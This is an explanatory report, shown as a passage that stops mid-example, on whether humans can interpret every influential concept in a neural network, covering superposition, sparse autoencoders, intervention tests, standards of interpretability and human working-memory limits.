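# Can humans interpret every influential concept in a neural network?

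## What it means to break a network into readable parts

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by hand. Engineers choose an architecture, set its weights to random numbers, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The trained network may translate, play chess or sort photographs, but a person reading its weights as a table of numbers would learn almost nothing about how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this by finding the intermediate quantities that the network computes and the steps that lead from one to the next.

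The most ambitious interpretability researchers want a whole-model decomposition, which would cover all the influential parts of a network and give each one a description a person can read. Their reason for wanting parts is mostly practical. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) saw no way to search the internal states of a large network unless those states split into components "each of which we can understand on its own". An earlier Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), says that decomposition is what lets people reason about a model without holding all of it in mind at once. But splitting something into parts doesn't make the parts readable, and nothing in the training procedure requires them to be.

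### Activations, neurons and directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Each number corresponds roughly to one neuron in the layer. Most current work treats a list of *n* activations as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space.

A feature is a variable inside the network that the network computes and can use. Often it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The concept is whatever distinction among inputs the feature tracks, such as French text versus everything else. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idealised picture as a weighted sum:

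$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \approx x \cdot v_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, each $v_i$ is an arrow of length one that stands for a feature, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature on this input. The second half of the formula recovers the strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's arrow, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

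In an invented layer with two neurons, the direction for French text is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for computer code is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it. An input produces the activation (2, 1). The French reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the code reading is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. So the layer holds French at strength 2 and code at strength 1. Perhaps the input is a program with French comments. We couldn't tell this from either neuron alone, because both concepts contribute to each neuron's value. The first neuron's value of 2, for example, is 1.2 from French plus 0.8 from code.

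The network can take the same reading. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so weights of 0.6 and 0.8 let it pick out French in a single step. Elhage and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons to expect features to be directions. However, the arrow used to read a feature can differ from the one used to write it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose written arrows are not at right angles. A probe for "cat" still works perfectly as long as it is at right angles to the "happy" arrow.

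### Why single neurons mislead

A natural first step is to interpret neurons one at a time. This sometimes works, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

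The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. With only two neurons, three features can't all be at right angles to one another. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose red, green and blue are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only red is present, at strength 1, red reads 1 and green and blue each read −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes the error completely. If red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present at that strength, they cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together.

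Elhage and colleagues checked whether training actually finds such arrangements. They gave a tiny network five features of differing importance and made it squeeze them through two dimensions and rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the list of five feature strengths and $h$ is the two-number activation. Training penalised errors in $x'$, giving more weight to the more important features. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time (80% sparsity), it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% sparsity it kept all five, as a pentagon. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

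Superposition probably happens in large language models too, but the toy result doesn't settle it, and the researchers who produced that result called it very unclear what generalises to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, still classes superposition in language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues derived one such cause. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly and must guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the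 loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

On either explanation, an unreadable neuron is poor evidence of an unreadable concept. It may be several perfectly ordinary concepts on one wire.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

If the features are hidden among the neurons, one can try to extract them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the rewriting has this form:

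$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b)+b_e\big)_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry, an arrow of length one. The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength at which entry $i$ is active on this input, and it is zero for most entries. The matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $b$ and $b_e$ are further numbers that the autoencoder learns. Training minimises two things at once:

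$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rewritten one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the total strength of the features multiplied by a number λ that the researcher sets. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but a count has no slope for training to follow. The arrows have to stay at length one because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by making all the strengths tiny and the arrows long.

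The penalty also shrinks the estimated strength of features. If an activation contains one feature at strength 2 and λ is 0.4, the total loss is lowest at an estimate of 1.8, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues describe several newer designs that avoid this shrinkage. The simplest, the top-*k* autoencoder, keeps the *k* strongest entries and sets the others to zero.

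The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of activations from a 512-neuron layer in a one-layer language model. They studied one with 4,096 entries in detail.

The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity, but neither term measures whether humans can understand the dictionary entries. After training, a researcher (or, these days, usually a language model) collects the inputs that activate each entry most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Training doesn't guarantee that this will ever work, so researchers have to measure how often it does.

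### Three claims, easily confused

Three claims about networks need to be separated, because the success of this method has made it tempting to accept them all at once. Lewis Smith, then working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, questioned the combined picture in a 2024 post about what he called the strong feature hypothesis.

The first is that features are linear directions, which is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adopt Smith's division of it into a weak form (some features are directions) and a strong form (all of them are). The weak form has much support, though Lee and colleagues complain that it is nearly impossible to refute, since anyone can dismiss a counterexample as not being one of the "some". Counterexamples to the strong form include the days of the week, which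 lie on a circle in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strong version of the claim "almost certainly false" for models of this type.

Researchers can also fail to find a direction because they looked for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

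The second claim is that all of the network's computation consists of such features and operations on them, so a large enough catalogue would be complete. This is the strong feature hypothesis in the narrow sense, though Smith often used the name for a package that includes the third claim too. He doubted the second claim, mainly for a reason he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store anywhere as a variable. For example, when the chess program AlphaZero rates one move above another because of a search through hundreds of positions, the rating exists somewhere as a number, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. There is also a regress argument. If a network "knows" how a knight moves by looking up an internal rule, something still has to apply that rule, and eventually some part of the network must act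 without looking up a further rule.

The third claim, the monosemanticity assumption, is that each basic feature stands for one thing a human can understand in isolation. Researchers often include this assumption in their definitions. Elhage and colleagues define decomposability as the property that representations consist of "independently understandable features", which combines the claim that there are parts with the claim that the parts are readable. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for a representation that corresponds to a *human-interpretable* concept, although they also insist that a concept need not have any natural human description. Under that definition of "feature", an unreadable feature is a contradiction in terms, so we can no longer ask whether every feature is readable. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, prefer to define features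 as independent components of the model, whether or not they match human concepts. This definition is better for finding out whether features do match human concepts, because it doesn't assume the answer.

The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. Even if a network computes everything with linear features, some of them could be hard to interpret. Smith's example is a loop counter, the variable in an ordinary program that records how many times a step has run. A network could represent such a variable linearly, as a direction, and use it in its computation. But a researcher who collected the inputs that activate it most strongly might find nothing in common among them, because the counter doesn't describe the input. It makes sense only to someone who already understands the procedure that uses it.

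Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a similar mechanism that other researchers have reported in actual language models. These models appear to mark two words as belonging together by giving them matching "ID vectors", much as a database links two records through a shared number. The particular vector could be close to random, as long as different IDs stay far apart, so it may have no meaning beyond showing which words belong together.

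The independence runs the other way too. The circle of weekdays breaks the strong linear claim, and anyone can read it.

The loop counter is a counterexample to the monosemanticity assumption as stated, which requires features to be understandable "in isolation". It does not show that any concept is beyond human understanding. Programmers understand loop counters, and Wattenberg and Viégas explained the ID mechanism in a paragraph. These cases rule out interpreting every feature one at a time from the inputs that activate it. A person who also knows what the rest of the network does with the variable may have no trouble understanding it.

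This report therefore examines the claim that a person can come to understand every influential concept in a neural network well enough to predict when it applies. A concept is influential if removing or altering it inside the network measurably changes what the network does. This claim is more generous to human readers than the monosemanticity assumption because it allows them context, time, good explanations and aids. It must still hold for every influential concept, because a decomposition that leaves some of them unexplained doesn't cover the whole model.

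Humans may be unable to interpret some influential concepts, for two main reasons. Some concepts may be high-bandwidth, meaning that they depend jointly on more parts than a person can hold in mind at once and have no short summary in familiar terms. Others may be unrecognisable because they are defined over properties of the input that humans cannot perceive, such as certain spatial frequencies or colours.

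## What counts as influential and what counts as interpretable

The answer is trivial if either "influential" or "interpretable" is defined too loosely. If any effect on the output counts as influence, the answer is no, because a hard enough push along even a random direction in activation space will change the output, and a random direction contains nothing to understand. If naming a concept counts as interpreting it, the answer is yes, because anyone can call a feature "number 731". For the question to be useful, researchers have to specify how they test for influence and what standard an interpretation must meet.

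### Changing a feature and watching the output

Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature while the network runs. They can remove it (ablation), replace its strength with that from another input (patching), or add to it (steering).

In the invented two-neuron layer, the activation (2, 1) combined French text at strength 2 along (0.6, 0.8) with computer code at strength 1 along (0.8, −0.6). To ablate French, a researcher subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and runs the later layers on the remaining (0.8, −0.6), where code still reads 1. To patch in the value from a French novel where French has strength 4, the researcher replaces the original 2 with 4, which gives (3.2, 2.6). To steer by 3, the researcher adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original activation, which gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises French to 5. If the network writes less French after ablation and more after steering,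 the feature has influence.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, a paper on network concepts that may have no human counterpart, write such tests in the notation of causal inference. Slightly simplified, a feature has influence if

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z')) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$$

Here $Z$ is the feature's strength, $z$ is its original value, $z'$ is the value the researcher replaces it with, and $Y$ is some measured output. The *do* means the researcher set the value rather than waiting for inputs on which it occurred. French inputs differ from English ones in many ways, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the feature's effect.

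Each kind of intervention can mislead. Setting a feature to zero in an ablation can put the network in a state it never normally enters, because the feature's resting level may not be zero. Steering shows that later layers respond when a feature is changed, but they might respond even if the network rarely relies on that feature. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each intervention with random changes of the same size and checking that the text stays fluent. They also recommend finding candidate features on one set of data and testing them on another, because a search through many features and outputs will turn up striking coincidences.

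Even a careful researcher may intervene on the wrong part of a network. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews evidence that the network can still recover the information an intervention was supposed to remove, or that the intervention can damage other properties associated with the target. Both happen in the two-neuron layer if someone ablates the first neuron instead of the French direction. The activation becomes (0, 1), which leaves a French reading of 0.8 and lowers the code reading from 1 to −0.6.

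### From "it matters" to "it stands for something"

An intervention can show that a direction matters without showing what it is about. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions that connect the two. In the paraphrase by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a pattern of activations represents a property, such as being in French, if it meets all of them:

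- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property, enough for a researcher to train a probe (a small classifier) that reads the property from them.
- **Use.** The network uses this information, so its performance drops when a researcher removes it.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. If a researcher patches the French signal into an English input, the network becomes more likely to treat that input as French.

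A successful probe shows only that the information condition is met. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called this a main limitation of the method. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, raises the same problem but allows that interventions can help with it. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), researchers can also get evidence for the misrepresentation condition by shifting the activations towards the correct value. If the network's performance improves, this suggests that it had been acting on a wrong value.

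*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's misrepresentation condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still help a model succeed at a particular task. It also argues that Harding's conditions are less general than a theory of representation should be, because they are relative to a task.

For a concept to count as influential, it is enough that a feature carries information about it and that the network uses that information. Testing for misrepresentation is still a valuable check, because it requires the output to change in the way we would expect from the concept, not just to change. Influence also seems hard to define without reference to a task. A feature for Korean text may do nothing on English input and a lot on Korean input, so a claim about influence has to specify a range of inputs and outputs. "Measurably" also has to mean more than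 random changes of the same size would produce, or a large enough sample would make everything influential.

### Readable features that do nothing

In practice, one condition can hold without another. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on three artificial languages. Because the researchers had written the grammars, they knew which variables a network would need to track. Each network learned to produce valid strings more than 99% of the time. They then trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of each network.

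One of the languages consists of arithmetic with the operator written first. A reader can tell when an expression is complete by counting the expressions still missing. The count starts at 1. An operator that takes *n* arguments adds *n* − 1, and a digit subtracts 1. For "plus 3 negate 5", the count goes from 1 to 2, then 1, 1 and 0, and at 0 the expression is complete.

Menon and colleagues found a dictionary entry that was active when a sequence needed exactly one more expression, with a correlation of 0.972 (1 would be a perfect match). They held the entry at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum while the network finished some sequences. If the network relied on the entry, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression (or a low value should have, if the sign was reversed). Four of the unfinished sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the network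 wrote exactly that many at every setting.

The same thing happened in a language modelled on simple English. An entry for adjectives matched its description with a correlation of 0.985. Only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, so raising or lowering the entry's value should change how many nouns the network produces. The researchers tried eleven values and saw essentially no change in the mix of nouns, verbs and other words, or in the share of grammatical sentences.

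These networks probably do use counters and adjectives, since they could hardly write valid strings without keeping track of such things. Menon and colleagues infer that the arithmetic network computes a counter. But they changed only one entry at a time, and the autoencoder in which they found the adjective entry could keep 128 of its 1,024 entries active at once, so others may well have carried the same information. The entry's arrow may also have pointed slightly away from the direction that the later layers use.

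A second experiment supports this more cautious reading. The researchers added a term to the autoencoder's training loss:

$$L_{\text{caus}} = d\big(g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2),\; \lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)\big)$$

The lists $l_1$ and $l_2$ hold the strengths of all the dictionary entries at two words in the same sentence. The rest of the network, $g$, turns those strengths into an output, $d$ is the squared distance, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = ½, the term penalises the autoencoder unless a half-and-half mix of entries leads to a half-and-half mix of outputs. Training with this term produced a new adjective entry, and changing it did shift the mix of words in the expected way, though sentences quickly became ungrammatical as the shift grew. The method has its own bias, since it found entries only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, where the choice of the next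 word doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, and none in the arithmetic language.

So the concept "adjective" failed the test with one arrow and passed it with another. A failed intervention is good evidence against the arrow that was tested, but much weaker evidence against the concept.

It is unclear how often this happens in large models. Menon and colleagues expect it to, but they also cite features with obvious effects, such as one for Arabic text and one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A high proportion of readable dictionary entries doesn't establish that the influential concepts are readable, because some of the readable entries may have no effect. An unreadable entry is a counterexample to the claim only once someone has shown that it has an effect.

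### Four standards for understanding a concept

Someone who calls a feature interpretable may mean any of four things, and each is usually harder to achieve than the one above it:

1. *Recognising examples.* Shown the inputs on which the feature is most active plus one intruder, a person can spot the intruder.
2. *Giving a name.* The person can put into words what the examples have in common.
3. *Predicting new cases.* The person can tell whether the feature will be active on inputs they haven't seen, including near misses.
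4. *Explaining the computation.* The person can say how the network gets from the input to the feature, step by step.

Suppose a language model answers email for a restaurant, and one of its features is most active on sentences like "I'm afraid we're full on Friday". The feature is influential because ablating it cuts the share of replies that propose another date from 60% to 35%, while random changes of the same size move that share by at most 2 points.

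People who see the feature's strongest examples spot the intruder at once, and they name the feature "polite refusal". They then use the name to predict when the feature is active in 200 new sentences, half of which activate it and half of which are near misses. They correctly pick out 90 of the 100 active sentences but also include 40 of the others, so they are right 75% of the time. Someone then uses a program to list the 40 false alarms side by side and notices that they are all final refusals, like "We're sorry, but we don't cater for weddings". The feature seems to track refusals that leave something open. Using this new description on another 200 sentences, people pick out 96 of the active sentences and wrongly include 6 of the others, so they are right 95% of the time. Nobody knows how the network works out that a refusal leaves something open.

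Whether the feature is interpretable depends on the accuracy required, who is interpreting it, and what tools they have. It is interpretable if 90% accuracy is enough, but not if the job demands 99%. It is interpretable to people who read English, and the answer also changed when they got a program for sorting their mistakes, although the network stayed the same.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations are always relative in this way to the concepts the interpreter starts with and to the interpreter's goal. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. The choice can matter a lot. If the refusal feature is active on one sentence in a thousand,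 the description "never active" is useless even though it is right 99.9% of the time on ordinary text.

The interpreter's prior knowledge also mattered in the work of Menon and colleagues. They inspected the dictionary entries by hand instead of asking a language model to describe them, because the model might not know the grammars they used. They also began with a list of variables that each grammar should require. Someone who saw the same strings of symbols without that list might never have thought of a counter.

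The standards aren't strictly ordered, since a loop counter may fail the test of recognising examples and still pass the two harder tests, prediction and explanation. Even good predictions may not show how the network computes its answer. In the arithmetic language, one can find the places where exactly one expression is missing by keeping a counter, or by the clumsier method of jumping from each operator to the end of its second-to-last argument. Both methods give the same answers, so a researcher has to look at the intermediate steps to tell which one the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at each layer and not only its final output.

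Prediction is the right standard for the claim about influential concepts. Recognizing or naming a concept is too easy a test, as "polite refusal" shows. Explaining the computation mostly requires knowledge about the network rather than the concept. People can understand what French is without knowing how a network detects it, though a decomposition of the whole model would also require that knowledge.

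The prediction standard still needs to limit which aids a person can use. Someone who could consult a copy of the network could predict every feature perfectly without understanding any of them. So could someone with a complete list of the inputs on which each feature is active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, meaning a description that is shorter than the data but still lets someone reproduce or predict it. They add that compression isn't sufficient, since zipping a file doesn't help anyone understand it. A fair rule would therefore allow notes, diagrams, training, and programs that count or sort, as long as the person makes the prediction from a description much shorter than the list of cases.

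### Two definitions of the remainder

Two recent papers use sets to describe any influential concepts that fail this standard, but their definitions are less similar than they look.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the machine's concepts and $C_H$ for the human's. $C_M \setminus C_H$ contains the machine concepts that people don't already understand. People could learn some of these through effort, translation or good explanations. The alien concepts, $C_A$, are only those that can't effectively be put into human terms, so $C_A$ is a subset of $C_M \setminus C_H$. This definition leaves open whether any alien concepts matter to a network's behaviour. The paper offers a hopeful conjecture on that question, called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

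Pierucci and colleagues start from $M$, the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. Within it, $H$ contains those that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. Everything else is the "xeno-semantic space":

$$X = M \setminus H, \qquad H \subseteq M$$

Suppose a network trained on photographs has three influential concepts: dogs, a texture that nobody has named but anyone could learn in a minute, and a concept U that no explanation could convey. Its human interpreters have the concepts of dogs and irony. Then $C_M \setminus C_H$ contains the texture and U, while $C_A$ contains only U. Irony is in $C_H$ but not in $H$, because $H$ includes only concepts that this model has.

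What belongs to $X$ is less clear. $X$ contains both the texture and U if "available" means available today, but only U if it means available to humans at all. Pierucci and colleagues don't settle on one reading. They introduce their subject as concepts that humans are incapable of representing, but they also hope to understand some xeno-representations eventually. Their first imaginary example, the "Echoid", is a feature that makes distant words more likely to share some aspect of spelling, and they say that people could describe it completely.

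Only concepts in the narrower set $C_A$ would refute the claim, and this report calls them untranslatable. Concepts that people could learn, such as the texture, are merely unfamiliar. Untranslatable concepts are much harder to observe, because researchers' failure to understand a feature shows only that it is outside $C_H$ for now. One good explanation would show that the concept is translatable, but no number of failed attempts can prove that it isn't.

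### Things that only look untranslatable

A researcher who has stared at a feature's strongest examples and found no pattern may be looking at something quite ordinary.

A feature that seems uninterpretable could be a polysemantic unit, which represents more than one thing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish a representation's vehicle, the neuron or direction inside the network, from its content, the thing it represents. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is one vehicle with two contents. Researchers can sort the examples that activate it into groups and look for a separate direction for each group. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, so it is worth trying several before concluding that a feature can't be interpreted.

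It can be hard to tell whether a feature represents one concept or several. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. These might be three concepts sharing a direction, or one concept, roughly "overturned expectation". If the examples can be separated into directions that the network uses independently, the feature combined several concepts. If they stay together across different decompositions, and altering the feature has a similar effect in all three settings, a single concept is more plausible.

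A second possibility is noise. There are vastly more ways to divide up a network's possible activations than there are distinctions the network makes, and Pierucci and colleagues exclude arbitrary divisions and accidental correlations from their definition of a representation. An apparent pattern that disappears on new data, or a direction that has no more effect than random ones, leaves nothing to interpret. (A feature can of course be real and idle, like the first adjective entry, but then it isn't influential either.)

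Memorised cases are more awkward because they can have influence. Networks sometimes store particular answers instead of learning a rule, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks trained on randomised data may do nothing else. Suppose a feature is active on forty unrelated passages from the training data and makes the network reproduce whatever came next. The signs of memorisation are that the feature doesn't extend to new cases and may stop responding when someone rewords a passage. The only accurate description of the feature is the list of passages. That list fails the demand for a short description because there is no general concept to describe, although a person can read every item on it.

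Finally, a concept may be easy to understand but have no name. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, where English has one. English speakers can follow the distinction as soon as someone points it out. Pierucci and colleagues also imagine a feature that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to contain the letter *a*. No language has a word for that, and nobody would guess it from a handful of examples, but one sentence is enough to explain it.

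## Concepts with too many parts for working memory

A feature that concerns the letter *a* in the first and fifteenth words of a text is easy to explain, partly because it involves only two words. A feature that depended on two hundred words at once might be much harder, even if every one of those words were familiar. The argument that some concepts are too big for people has three premises:

1. People can combine only a few items at once in working memory, the small store that holds whatever they are thinking about.
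2. Some useful concepts depend jointly on many parts, so that knowing a few of the parts isn't enough to tell whether the concept applies.
3. A neural network has no such limit on how many parts it can combine.

If all three are true, a network could learn useful concepts that don't fit in human working memory. People might still understand them, because a concept with many parts may have a short summary, and people have ways to work around their limited memory. Psychologists have tested the premise about people for seventy years, but their experiments can't show whether trained networks contain such concepts.

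### How many items people can combine

The most famous estimate of the limit is seven, from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which describes two different limits. In one type of experiment, listeners heard a single tone and had to say which of a known set it was. They rarely made mistakes with a set of four tones but often did with five or more. However large the set, their answers carried no more information than correctly identifying one of about six tones would. In another type, people heard a list and repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five English words, although a word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit. Miller concluded that memory for lists is limited by the number of chunks, which are whatever the person has learned to treat as single units.

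Cowan (2001) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that the true limit is lower, about four chunks on average. People reach seven by silently rehearsing the list or by grouping items. One of Cowan's examples is the string "fbicbsibmirs", which has twelve letters but only four chunks for someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Researchers can prevent rehearsal and grouping by showing too many items too briefly, or by making people repeat a single word while the list is presented.

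Psychologists still dispute the number. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a four-unit model with a seven-unit one in five experiments. Psychologists also disagree about what the limit consists of. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* lists several candidates: slots for objects, the objects' features, the relations among them, a continuous resource, and interference between memories. The argument about networks doesn't depend on the exact number, since four and seven are both far smaller than two hundred.

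The kind of limit matters, because repeating a list only requires a person to hold the items, while understanding a joint concept requires relating them to one another. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had participants remember lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, but their errors were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. They still knew which words they had seen, but had lost the temporary link between each word and, say, its place in the list.

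Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested the ability to relate variables more directly, in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked people to interpret statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people rate fresh carrot cake 9 and frozen carrot cake 4, but fresh chocolate cake 8 and frozen chocolate cake 6. Freshness adds 5 points to carrot cake and only 2 to chocolate cake, so the two-way interaction is

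$$(9-4)-(8-6)=3$$

A three-way interaction is how much this 3 changes with another variable, such as whether the cake has icing. Each extra yes/no variable doubles the number of ratings, so a graph of a three-way interaction has 8 bars, a four-way interaction 16, and a five-way interaction 32.

The participants were 30 academics and graduate students experienced with this type of graph. They had to complete a verbal description to match the bars. To make sure the difficulty didn't just come from the number of bars, the researchers compared, for example, one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions that used the same number of bars. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and performance on a five-way interaction was no better than chance. One participant said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back"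 (University of Queensland press release, 2005).

A person can compute a five-way interaction on paper by turning 32 numbers into 16 differences, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes 31 subtractions. So the experiment doesn't support Halford's further claim, in the same press release, that we wouldn't be able to understand a five-dimensional world. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* states the adult limit more carefully, as four entities "related in a single decision". A person who can spread the work over several decisions can handle more.

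### Small concepts can be hard too

A concept's difficulty depends on more than its number of parts. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, taught 215 people to recognise invented species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in three or four yes/no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. For each species, participants saw all the members and non-members on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every amoeba individually. Feldman tested 41 types of rule.

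He measured each rule by its Boolean complexity, which is the number of features, counting repeats, in the shortest formula that expresses the rule using "and", "or" and "not". "Large and dark, or large and light" reduces to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

With three features and four members, there are six types of rule. Listing the members takes 12 mentions of a feature for every type, but the shortest formulas have lengths 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. This matches the order of difficulty that other psychologists had found in 1961. The hardest type includes an amoeba if it has an even number of the three features. This rule involves only three features, but stating it with "and", "or" and "not" takes nearly as many mentions as listing the members.

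Across all 41 types, people did worse as complexity increased. Complexity and one other factor, whether the smaller group was the one labelled as the species, together explained about half of the variation in their scores. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but noted that it came from a restricted domain. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, later found that description length also gave a good account of how well people learned a wide range of two-dimensional categories.

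Complex rules also seem harder for networks to learn. *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* found that a concept's logical complexity correlated with the effort a simple neural network needed to learn it. The study covered only concepts with up to four properties, but it is a reason to doubt the premise that networks have no limit. Networks do have one advantage over people, because a single neuron can combine hundreds of values in one step. In the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a later part of the network could weigh all 512 neurons of the layer at once, though this ability doesn't make every combination easy to learn.

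### Wide rules, long rules and slow rules

A rule can depend on many parts and still be simple. Suppose a concept applies when an odd number of 12 listed parts are present. There are 4,096 combinations, and changing any single part changes the answer, so someone who knows whether 11 of the parts are present still has to guess. But a person can apply the rule by going down the list and switching between "even" and "odd" at each part that is present, which only requires remembering the current word.

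This is the same kind of rule as Feldman's hardest type, extended to more features. It is long when written with only "and", "or" and "not", but fits in one sentence that uses the word "odd". Whether a concept has a short summary therefore depends on which terms the reader already knows. The rule could also be very hard to discover from examples, since no single part makes the concept any more likely to apply.

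An arbitrary rule assigns yes or no to each combination of parts without a pattern, as if by coin toss, so it has no short summary in any language. With *n* parts there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so the rule needs a table with 16 entries for 4 parts and 1,048,576 entries for 20. Reading the larger table aloud at one entry per second would take 12 days. A better vocabulary wouldn't help with most such rules, because there are far more possible tables than short descriptions. Each entry takes one bit, and in any fixed language fewer than one table in a thousand has a description 11 or more bits shorter than the table.

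No human could understand a typical rule of this kind over 20 parts except by looking up the answers. A network would have trouble with it too, because the answer for one combination doesn't help predict the others. Training would have to cover every combination, and the network would only be memorising the results. So although arbitrary tables most clearly exceed human memory, they are bad examples of *useful* concepts.

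Other rules are slow to apply because they require many steps in sequence. One example is the concept of a whole number that needs more than 100 steps to reach 1, where each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. The number 26 needs 10 steps and 27 needs 111. Mathematicians know no formula that gives the count directly, so people have to work through the steps. Working memory is hardly an obstacle, because they only need to keep track of the current number and the count, and they can write both on paper.

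A more serious candidate for a high-bandwidth concept would have to be wide, have a long description, and still be easy for a network to learn. A weighted sum of many parts can meet all three conditions.

### A sum of two hundred parts

Suppose a bank's network assesses loan applications, and one of its features adds up 200 yes/no facts about the applicant:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{200} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is +1 if fact $i$ is true of the applicant and −1 if it is false. The weight $w_i$ is +1 for some facts and −1 for others, so all the facts matter equally but some count in favour and others against. The feature is active if the total is above zero. We assume that each fact is true of half the applicants and that the facts are independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help to guess the rest.

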